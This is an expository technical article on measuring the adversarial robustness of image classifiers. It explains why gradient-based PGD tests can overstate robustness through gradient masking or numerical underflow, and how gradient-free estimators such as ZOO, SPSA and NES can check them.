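# Gradient-free attacks as a check on gradient-based tests of adversarial robustness

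## How robustness is measured with gradients, and how gradients can mislead

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that even classifiers that are accurate on ordinary pictures can misclassify pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. Such an altered picture is called an adversarial example, and a procedure for producing one is called an attack.

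Researchers measure robustness by attacking a model, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), and counting the test images the model still gets right. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the model's error grows as that pixel changes. PGD repeatedly changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) still treats PGD as the standard test.

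PGD fails on models whose gradients carry no useful information. It finds no adversarial examples even though many exist, so the model looks robust when it is not. Evaluators therefore also run gradient-free attacks, which use only the model's outputs, even when they know all of its parameters. SPSA and NES estimate a gradient by comparing outputs at nearby inputs, while Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. How useful this check is depends on what the gradient-based test measures.

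### Threat model and robust accuracy

A claim of robustness needs a statement of what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this the threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Here the goal is any wrong answer. The attacker knows the model completely, its parameters included, which researchers call the white-box setting. And the attacker may add any perturbation that has norm at most ε and leaves a valid image. For an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, the allowed set is

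$$S(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^d : \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale that image files use for brightness. An ℓ∞ budget is only meaningful below 0.5, because at ε = 0.5, as Carlini and colleagues point out, an attacker can turn every picture into the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

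They concede that this threat model is highly limited and matches real attackers poorly, but defend it because it is exact and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. The assumption of full knowledge comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. An attacker with full knowledge may still ignore the gradient, so any adversarial example that a gradient-free attack finds counts against a white-box claim.

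A model is robust at $x$ if it classifies every point of $S(x)$ correctly. Its true robust accuracy is the share of test images at which it is robust. To find out, one would have to solve what Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call the inner maximization, the bracketed part of

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big],$$

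where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct class and $L$ for a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Attacking a model means working on the inner problem. The outer one describes adversarial training, in which developers train a network on the adversarial examples that an attack produces along the way.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of ordinary size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the loss, as a function of them, has many separate peaks. So an evaluator runs an attack $A$, which returns one candidate $A(x)$ from the allowed set. If the model misclassifies the candidate, that settles the matter for this image: the model is not robust there. If the model gets the candidate right, nothing follows about the other points of the set. Every image at which the model is robust survives every attack, and some others may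 survive too. Hence, for any attack whatever,

$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy measured with } A.$$

Measured robustness can err only by being too high, whereas an ordinary test score may come out too high or too low by chance. Random testing does not help much. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails once in a billion cases. A second attack can help if the evaluator counts an image as robust only when it survives both. The measured robustness then falls or stays the same, and it remains an upper bound on the true figure.

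A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof about the network. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) note in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that proven bounds are usually too small to be useful unless developers train the network to have them. In 2018 the methods also did not yet scale to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Where both a lower and an upper bound exist, they can confine the true value to a narrow range. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) evaluated a network for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its developers had reported 96.38% under attack. AutoAttack, the ensemble of three gradient attacks and Square Attack that Croce and Hein proposed, lowered that figure to 93.96%,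 only 0.64 percentage points above the proven bound. Most models have only an upper bound, and its distance from the true value is unknown.

### Projected gradient descent and its losses

For the ℓ∞ norm, one step of PGD is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. The update keeps only the sign, so each pixel moves up or down by the full step size α, which is the steepest climb available under an ℓ∞ limit. The projection Π then clips each value, first to within ε of the original and then to the range of valid pixels. For example, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, four upward steps take a pixel from 100 to 108 on the 255 scale. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection sets it back to 108. With a single step of size ε, the method becomes the older fast gradient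 sign method, which needs less computation but is much weaker.

Evaluators usually start from a random point in the set instead of the image itself, and they may repeat the run from several starting points and keep the result that is worst for the model. Durgule used 20 steps of size ε/4 and three starts. These settings reflect how hard the evaluator tried and are not part of the threat model.

The loss is another such choice. A classifier computes a raw score $z_j$, or logit, for each class $j$ and picks the largest. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Cross-entropy, the loss with which most developers train their networks, is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability:

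$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The margin loss leaves out the probabilities and compares logits directly:

$$m(x,y) = z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j.$$

The margin is negative exactly when the model misclassifies the image, so the attack minimizes it. (Croce and Hein use the opposite sign and maximize it, which is equivalent.) A model is robust at $x$ if and only if the smallest margin in $S(x)$ is above zero. Cross-entropy is less closely tied to the decision. With ten classes, a value above $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.3, guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have more. Below that value, the loss can rise without changing the decision.

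Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, preferred the margin because logits vary more linearly with the input than probabilities do, which makes them easier to optimize. The margin also gave a stronger attack on average when Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 models under ℓ∞ attack. The strongest common version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin.

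### The universal first-order adversary

If the loss has many separate peaks, PGD might stop on a low one and miss a much higher one nearby. To test for this, Mądry and colleagues took five example images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points, and recorded the loss at which each run levelled off. The values clustered tightly, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The runs had reached different peaks of about the same height. These peaks lay about as far from each other as random points in the allowed set, at angles close to 90 degrees, and the loss dipped on the line between any two of them.

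This led the authors to conjecture that a first-order attacker, one who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will not find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. If so, PGD would be a universal first-order adversary, and a network that withstands it would withstand every other first-order attack. They compared this idea to modern cryptography, which promises security against opponents with limited computing power but not against unlimited ones.

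The conjecture has held up well on the original networks. Three years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on them, which lowered the reported robust accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. These are small corrections in a field where the robust accuracy of published defenses has often fallen to zero.

Mądry and colleagues say that their experiments do not rule out isolated peaks with far higher loss, but suggest that gradient methods have trouble finding them. Their conjecture covers only attackers who use gradients. An attacker who could evaluate the model but get no gradient feedback seemed weaker to them, so they would not have expected a gradient-free attack to beat PGD. The tight clusters of final losses were also observed in particular networks, and the argument does not imply that they will appear in networks built or trained differently. When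 Mosbach and colleagues repeated the experiment on a differently trained MNIST network, with 10,000 starts per image, the final losses were scattered, and on some images only a lucky starting point led to an adversarial example.

### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when it has adversarial examples that its gradients do not lead to. The simplest way to build such a model on purpose, given by Uesato and colleagues, is to replace the softmax at the end of a network with a hard maximum, which outputs 1 for the winning class and 0 for the others. The model's decisions and adversarial examples stay the same, but its gradient is now zero almost everywhere, so PGD does not move from its starting point.

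In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from the design of a defense, and they divide it into three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense uses an operation that has no derivative, such as rounding pixel values, or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. If the model resizes each image by a random amount before classifying it, a gradient computed for one random draw may be of little use for the next. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, for instance when a defense runs an optimization loop to clean the image before classifying it. The unrolled loop is in effect an extremely deep network, and the derivative shrinks to nothing or grows extremely large as it is propagated back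 through the layers.

For each form the three authors also found a way to restore a usable gradient. Where a preprocessing step $g$ changes the image only slightly, the attacker can run it as it is on the forward pass and pretend on the backward pass that it does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

If a defense is randomized, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. If it runs an optimization loop on the image, the attacker can write the image as a function of other variables, chosen so that the loop leaves it unchanged, and differentiate with respect to those variables. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports attacks using these methods on the nine defenses at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six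 of those completely and one partially. All of these attacks still used gradients, so a gradient-free attack is not the only way around obfuscated gradients, but it can be run without first working out which component causes them.

Training can also cause masking in a network with no suspicious component. Tramèr and colleagues described how adversarial training with the one-step fast gradient sign method may produce a network whose gradient near each training image points in a direction useless to an attacker. Such a network has learned to resist that attack but resists few others.

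A related problem is a rippled loss surface, and the best-known example is logit pairing. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) added a term to the training objective that rewards a network for giving similar logits to two inputs, such as an image and its adversarial version, and reported that accuracy under PGD on ImageNet rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye soon attacked such a model and cut its accuracy to 0.6%. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the model's loss surface as bumpier than that of ordinary networks, with small gradients around the starting point. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around test images for several networks of this family and found many local peaks. In such a network the gradient exists, is always the same for a given input, and is computed correctly, but following it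 leads only to the top of the nearest ripple.

### Masking, real robustness and weak attacks

When PGD fails on an image, there may be no adversarial example to find. Or there is one, and the gradient does not lead to it. Or the gradient would lead to it if the evaluator had chosen better settings. Uesato and colleagues give a formula for the difference between the first case and the other two. Write the true adversarial risk, and the risk measured with a particular attack $f$, as

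$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(x', y)\Big], \qquad \hat L(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of the model with parameters $\theta$. The model's obscurity to the attack is the gap between them:

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta, f).$$

Obscurity is never negative, since no attack can raise the loss above the worst case. If the loss counts errors, obscurity is the amount by which measured robust accuracy overstates true robust accuracy. Nobody can compute it directly, because it depends on the unknown true risk. But any other attack $g$ gives a lower bound, $\hat L(\theta, g) - \hat L(\theta, f)$, whenever that difference is positive. A second attack, gradient-free or not, can therefore show that the first was misleading. Obscurity also depends on the attack, so the same network may be badly obscured to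 PGD with one loss and hardly at all to PGD with another.

Experiments on MNIST by Mosbach and colleagues show how large the gap can get from settings alone. They measured the robust accuracy of three networks on 1,000 test images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 76.5 on the 255 scale. Two were trained with methods that are related to adversarial logit pairing but take less computation: clean logit pairing, which pairs only unaltered images, and logit squeezing, which keeps all logits small. The third had ordinary adversarial training.

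| Training method | PGD, 40 steps of 2.55, one start | PGD, 200 steps of 50, one start | PGD, 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first column used the usual settings for MNIST. Relative to these, the logit-squeezing network had an obscurity of at least 65.6 percentage points. The attack failed at these settings both because the model's surface was rippled and because the evaluator used small steps and a single start. The line between masking and a weak attack is blurred because PGD can cross the ripples with enough computation. The network with adversarial training lost 7.2 points when the attack was strengthened in the same way. This difference in response distinguishes the networks better than any single figure.

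Step size gives a similar signal. Croce and Hein ran PGD on CIFAR-10 networks with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, the last large enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other in one step. With these step sizes, cross-entropy PGD reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues to 44.93%, 44.83% and 46.46%. It reduced the accuracy of a defense by Mustafa and colleagues to 17.04%, 13.79% and 4.39%, so the largest steps gave the strongest attack by a wide margin. The full AutoAttack ensemble reduced that model's accuracy to 0.28%, compared with a published figure of 32.32%. Croce and Hein suggest that such defenses make the loss surface hard to climb by following gradients in the usual way, and that PGD with huge steps does better because it behaves like an informed random search.

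Out of cases like these have come routine checks. On the side of the attack, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the result changes, using at least ten random starts, and varying the step size and the loss. They note that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, though in one case a million proved necessary. On the side of the model, Athalye and colleagues list behaviours that should not occur if the gradients are sound:

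- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them;
- an attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed;
- a larger budget brings no more successes.

Each of these reverses an order that must hold if the stronger attack works. A white-box attacker can do everything a gradient-free attacker can, so if the white-box attack does worse, something is wrong with it. Finding no such reversal proves less. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect that some useless defenses would pass all of it.

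*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), an audit of quantum attention models, uses versions of these checks. It accepts a robustness claim only if four conditions hold: PGD fools the model at a budget of 3, twenty times the budget under test; SPSA does not reach a higher loss than PGD; the loss does not fall as the budget grows; and PGD beats a random perturbation. All 50 evaluated configurations passed. However, the audit checked one preselected example per configuration, which is weak evidence against a fault that may affect only some images.

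The way the loss and gradient change during an attack is a poorer guide to robustness. Durgule recorded the loss and gradient direction at every PGD step for small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Networks with clearly different robust accuracy produced similar average curves, and only the number of steps until the first error separated them well. A smoothly rising loss shows that the attack is making progress, but it does not show how close the model is to making a mistake.

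### Zero gradients from large logits

The plainest case of masking needs no defense mechanism at all, only large numbers. Multiply all the logits of a classifier by the same positive constant. The largest logit stays the largest, so every decision stays the same on every possible input, and with it the true robust accuracy. The gradient of the cross-entropy does change. Croce and Hein write it as

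$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y) = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

When the model is very confident and correct, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is tiny. This would do no harm in exact arithmetic, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign, but computers can round very small numbers to zero. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct class's logit is 10 higher than the other's. The other class's probability is about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$, and the gradient has a clear sign. If the logits are multiplied by ten, that probability drops to about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, which is below the smallest normal number in the usual 32-bit format, about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. If the computer rounds the probability to zero, the whole gradient and its sign are also zero, and PGD cannot move the input.

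Croce and Hein showed the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Without division, the gradient was zero in almost every coordinate and PGD had almost no effect. Division alone made the same attack work and sharply lowered the measured robust accuracy.

Their results on the whole test set show how misleading cross-entropy PGD can be on the undivided model. The model classified 81.30% of the unaltered images correctly. PGD with cross-entropy left 78.94% correctly classified at all three step sizes, with and without momentum. With the margin loss, PGD left between 40.2% and 42.3%, and AutoAttack left 40.22%. Cross-entropy PGD therefore overstated robust accuracy by at least 38.7 points. Varying only the step size would not have revealed this, because an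 attack that hardly moves the images also gives stable results. Atzmon and colleagues avoided this error, and their published figure was 43.17%.

Switching to the margin loss fixes this case, but it isn't guaranteed to work in general. The margin loss also changes with the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too. They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by the same factor doesn't change it. But DLR did worse than the plain margin on Atzmon and colleagues' network, leaving robust accuracy between 44.45% and 57.45% depending on the version of PGD.

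Gradients can also mislead in ordinary classifiers that nobody has tried to defend. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used 20 steps of PGD to attack networks trained to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. On the simpler of its two greyscale datasets, a ResNet-20, a standard convolutional network, had a zero gradient at the first step for all 500 marked and all 500 empty bubbles in the test. A linear classifier on the same data had no zero gradients. The task is so easy that the larger networks assigned almost all the probability to one class, which shrinks the gradient towards zero.

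A hand calculation through the last layer of a ResNet-20 shows how the zero gradients arise. For one image, the network produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, so the probability of the second class should have been about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, but the computation returned 0. The predicted probabilities were then exactly 1 and 0, which equalled the correct answer, so the gradient was zero there and in every earlier layer. A very similar image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave a second probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$, and its gradient was not zero. The problem appears in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the lower-precision number format that PyTorch uses by default on recent Nvidia chips can make it worse.

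Under a stronger, self-tuning version of PGD (APGD) with cross-entropy, that ResNet-20 kept a robust accuracy of 100% at every budget up to 255/255. At that budget the attacker can replace the picture with any other picture, so the true figure must be zero. With the margin loss, the accuracy stayed at 100% up to 8/255, fell to 50% at 64/255 and reached zero at 255/255. A second ResNet-20, trained on harder examples, had a robust accuracy under cross-entropy of 16.8% at 4/255 and 64.7% at 16/255, as if a stronger attacker did less damage. With the margin loss, it had no robustness at any of these budgets. Mahmood and colleagues warn that random starting points are not a reliable fix, because the gradient can be zero again after the first step.

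## Estimating gradients from function values with SPSA and NES

An attacker who cannot rely on a model's gradient can measure slopes instead. The attacker evaluates the loss at two nearby images, subtracts one value from the other and divides by the distance between them, which gives the average slope of the loss from one image to the other. For a loss $f$, an image $x$, a direction $v$ and a width $\delta$, this central difference is

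$$\frac{f(x+\delta v)-f(x-\delta v)}{2\delta} \approx v\cdot\nabla f(x).$$

A central difference estimates the slope of the loss along one direction from two queries, one a step δ forward and one a step δ back. If the loss is smooth, the error shrinks with the square of δ. The formula contains no derivative, so an attacker can compute it for a model that rounds its input or runs an optimization loop, where the exact gradient is missing or useless.

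One central difference gives the slope in a single direction, but a PGD step needs the slope for every pixel. ZOO, SPSA and NES all estimate the full gradient, but they choose the directions differently.

### ZOO: one pixel at a time

The simplest choice is to change one pixel value and leave the rest alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated the slope for pixel value $i$ as

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x+h e_i)-f(x-h e_i)}{2h},$$

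where $e_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ is 0.0001. The name is short for zeroth-order optimization, which uses the values of a function and none of its derivatives.

Estimating the slope for one pixel value takes two queries. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, accepts images with 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so one complete gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates their slopes, changes only those values and repeats. It makes the changes with Adam, an update rule that sets the step for each pixel value from running averages of its past slopes. For large images, Chen and colleagues first searched for a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels, which they enlarged to full size, and later sampled more often from regions where the perturbation had grown large. ZOO then succeeded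 about as often as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which it imitates, but took longer.

### SPSA: all pixels at once

Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992 as a general method for optimizing noisy functions. SPSA changes every pixel in each query. With the margin loss as $f$, one iteration starts from the current image $x_t$ and goes as follows.

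1. Draw $n$ random directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$. Each has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. For each direction, query the model at $x_t + \delta v_i$ and $x_t - \delta v_i$, and call the two losses $f_i^+$ and $f_i^-$. The measured slope is
$$s_i = \frac{f_i^+ - f_i^-}{2\delta}.$$
Divide $s_i$ by each entry of $v_i$ in turn to get one estimate for every pixel value. Dividing by ±1 is the same as multiplying by it, so the result is simply $s_i v_i$.
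3. Average the $n$ results to get the estimate $\hat g$.
4. Step against the estimate, to $x_t - \alpha \hat g$, since the attacker wants a smaller margin.
5. Project the result back into the allowed set.

A case with two pixels shows why the average is the gradient. Let $f(x) = 3x_1 - x_2$, so the gradient is (3, −1). In the direction (+1, +1) the slope is 2, and multiplying by the direction gives (2, 2). In the direction (+1, −1) the slope is 4, which gives (4, −4). Neither estimate is close to the gradient, but their average equals it. In general, the estimate for pixel $j$ from a single direction is that pixel's own slope plus the slopes of all the other pixels, each with a random sign. Over many directions these other terms cancel.

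In their main experiments, Uesato and colleagues replaced the plain step with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01. They used δ = 0.01, which is about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8,192 directions per iteration, for at most 100 iterations. Each attack started from a random point in the allowed set and stopped early if the margin fell below −5. The algorithm as written needs 16,384 queries per iteration, or about 1.6 million per image for an attack that runs all 100 iterations, though many attacks finished within ten. They chose these settings to find adversarial examples reliably, not to save queries, and on one slow defense they could test only 100 images instead of the usual 1,000.

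SPSA soon became a standard tool. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016, later updated), Papernot, Faghri and colleagues list it among the attacks in CleverHans, a public collection of attack code. They recommend it for models that have no derivative or whose gradients do not point in useful directions.

### NES: the gradient of a smoothed loss

Natural evolution strategies (NES) lead to almost the same formula from a different starting point. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, applied them to image classifiers that an attacker can only query. NES replaces the loss $F$ at the image $x$ with its average over a cloud of random points around $x$:

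$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal N(0, I)}\big[F(x+\sigma u)\big].$$

Each entry of $u$ comes from a normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the cloud. This smoothed loss has a gradient even where $F$ has none. To see this, write the average as an integral of $F(z)\,\pi(z)$ over all points $z$, where π is the density of the cloud centred on $x$. Moving $x$ moves the cloud and leaves $F(z)$ unchanged, so only the density has to be differentiated, and its derivative is $\pi(z)(z-x)/\sigma^2$. Since $z - x = \sigma u$, the result is

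$$\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(x+\sigma u)\,u\big].$$

An attacker estimates the right-hand side by drawing random directions and averaging. Ilyas and colleagues drew them in opposite pairs, $u$ and $-u$, which makes the estimate less noisy and turns it into an average of central differences:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i.$$

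The NES estimator is the SPSA formula with normally distributed entries in place of ±1, and it multiplies by the direction instead of dividing by it. Multiplying and dividing by ±1 give the same result, but dividing by normally distributed entries would not work, because some are very close to zero and have very large reciprocals.

Ilyas and colleagues then took PGD steps along the sign of the estimate. They attacked Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, using σ = 0.001 and 50 points per estimate. The attack had to make the model predict a particular wrong class, drawn at random for each image, which is harder than causing any error. It succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. That is enough for about 230 steps, and about 2% of the queries needed to estimate a single complete gradient with pixel-by-pixel differences.

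SPSA also follows a smoothed loss. The expected value of its estimate for one pixel is the average slope of the loss as that pixel moves from δ below its value to δ above it, while all the other pixels sit at random offsets of ±δ. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole family of estimators as giving, on average, the exact gradient of a smoothed function, so that attackers who use them are in effect optimizing that function.

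### Ripples and staircases

Because of the smoothing, these estimates can be useful where the exact gradient is not. Consider a loss with a single input, $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. It climbs steadily, with small ripples about 0.006 apart. The attacker wants to climb too. But the derivative, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −9 and 11 and is negative at about 47% of all points. An attacker who follows it in small steps goes the wrong way almost half the time, and stops at the top of the nearest ripple. The central difference is

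$$\frac{f(x+\delta)-f(x-\delta)}{2\delta} = 1 + \frac{0.01\,\sin(1000\,\delta)}{\delta}\cos(1000x).$$

With δ = 0.1, the fraction is at most 0.1 in absolute value, so the estimate stays between 0.9 and 1.1 and has the right sign everywhere.

This works only if the width is larger than the ripples. With δ = 0.0001, the width that ZOO uses, the formula gives values from −8.98 to 10.98, so the estimate reproduces the misleading derivative almost exactly. NES smooths slightly differently and multiplies the slope of the ripple by $e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}$. At σ = 0.001 this factor is 0.61, and the ripples still dominate. At σ = 0.01 it is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, which effectively removes the ripples.

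The staircase $f(x) = 0.01\lfloor 100x \rfloor$, where the brackets round down to a whole number, is the extreme case. It rises by 0.01 each time $x$ grows by 0.01, and its derivative is zero between the jumps, so PGD cannot move. A central difference with δ = 0.1 spans an interval of length 0.2, which always contains 20 jumps, so the estimate is 0.2/0.2 = 1, the overall slope of the staircase. With δ = 0.001, the interval contains a jump for only one in five values of $x$. The estimate is 5 at those values and 0 elsewhere, which is still correct on average but much noisier.

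The distance that a query moves an image also depends on how many pixels it changes. A ZOO query moves the image by 0.0001 in Euclidean distance. On Inception-v3, a typical NES query with σ = 0.001 changes every pixel value slightly and moves the image by about 0.5. SPSA with δ = 0.01 moves a CIFAR-10 image by 0.55 and a 224 × 224 ImageNet image by 3.9. SPSA therefore averages over much larger distances than ZOO, although both change each pixel imperceptibly. Uesato and colleagues gave this as a reason to use SPSA. They argued that an exact gradient gives the best direction for an infinitesimally small region, and that larger changes may be more informative if the loss is very uneven. They also cited a proof that SPSA can reach the global minimum of a function, but acknowledged that its conditions do not hold exactly for neural networks.

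Staircase functions are common in deployed systems. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text from page images. They saw only the output text, and their software rounded the image to 256 levels and compressed it as a JPEG before each query. Either operation can erase a small change, in which case the two queries return identical text and their difference is zero. They therefore planned to choose the width from 0.0001, 1, 2 and 4 brightness levels by testing which changes survive rounding. In a pilot study, the attack did not reach its success threshold on any of nine pages. A suitable width alone would not have been enough, since the attack used only four directions per step and at most 181 queries per page.

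### When the outputs are flat

Smoothing helps only if the loss varies among the points the attacker queries. If the loss is the same at all of them, every difference is zero, and SPSA and NES stop just as PGD does. If a model outputs 1 for the winning class and 0 for the others, its loss changes only at the boundaries between classes. The attacker learns nothing from its outputs until a query crosses a boundary, and by then the attacker has already found an error.

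Large logits can also make the loss flat, which affects gradients estimated from differences in loss values more than exact gradients. Mahmood and colleagues found a non-zero gradient for the scanned ballot image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1. The probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that the usual 32-bit format rounds it to exactly 1, so the cross-entropy is exactly zero and stays at zero for any small change to the image. An attacker who estimates the gradient from cross-entropy values therefore gets an estimate of zero, while ordinary PGD still has a non-zero gradient to follow.

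As with PGD, the remedy is the margin loss, which is 36.6 for this image and changes whenever the logits do. Attackers who receive only probabilities can compare their logarithms, as ZOO does. Chen and colleagues found this step essential because one class in a well-trained network often has a much higher probability than the others. Taking logarithms fails once the computer rounds a probability to zero, but an evaluator with full access to the model can always read the logits instead.

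If the width is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the two losses. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 100 are about 0.000008 apart, so a loss near 100 with a slope of 0.01 changes by less than one such gap between two queries 0.0002 apart. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) explain in *Prior Convictions* that a smaller width gives a more accurate but less reliable estimate, so attackers have to tune it. If the width is too large, smoothing removes not only ripples in the loss but also any small pocket of adversarial examples much narrower than the width. No single width suits every model, and an attack that fails at one width may still succeed at another.

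### The cost in many dimensions

The price of random directions is noise, and it grows with the number of pixels. Suppose the loss is linear over the region that the queries cover, and scale it so that its gradient $g$ has length 1. Each central difference is then exactly $v_i \cdot g$, and the SPSA estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i\cdot g)\,v_i.$$

The part of this vector that points along $g$ has length 1 on average. The rest is noise, and the average squared length of the whole vector shows how much there is:

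$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \frac{1}{n}\cdot d + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\cdot 1 = 1+\frac{d-1}{n}.$$

The term with $d$ comes from multiplying each direction with itself, because a vector of $d$ entries of ±1 always has squared length $d$. The other term comes from pairs of different directions, whose noise is independent and cancels. Dividing the useful part by the total length gives the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

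$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(d-1)/n}}.$$

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general theorem, which gives the same expression for directions drawn uniformly from a sphere.

A CIFAR-10 image has $d$ = 3,072, so the cosine is 0.20 with 128 directions and 0.85 with 8,192. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has $d$ = 150,528, so 8,192 directions give only 0.23. *QEBA* (2020), a paper on an attack that uses only the model's final decisions, puts the cosine at around 0.02 for 100 directions on such an image. This is close to the formula's 0.026 for loss values, which carry a little more information than decisions.

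By the same formula, reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about $d/3$ directions, or 1,024 for CIFAR-10 and about 50,000 for ImageNet, with two queries for each. An exact gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as a few queries. On small images, even pixel-by-pixel differences can be more accurate than SPSA. In the linear case, they recover the whole gradient of a CIFAR-10 model exactly with 3,072 pairs of queries, whereas SPSA with 8,192 pairs reaches a cosine of 0.85. The advantages of random directions on such images are that they give a rough estimate after very few queries and that their long steps smooth out ripples in the loss.

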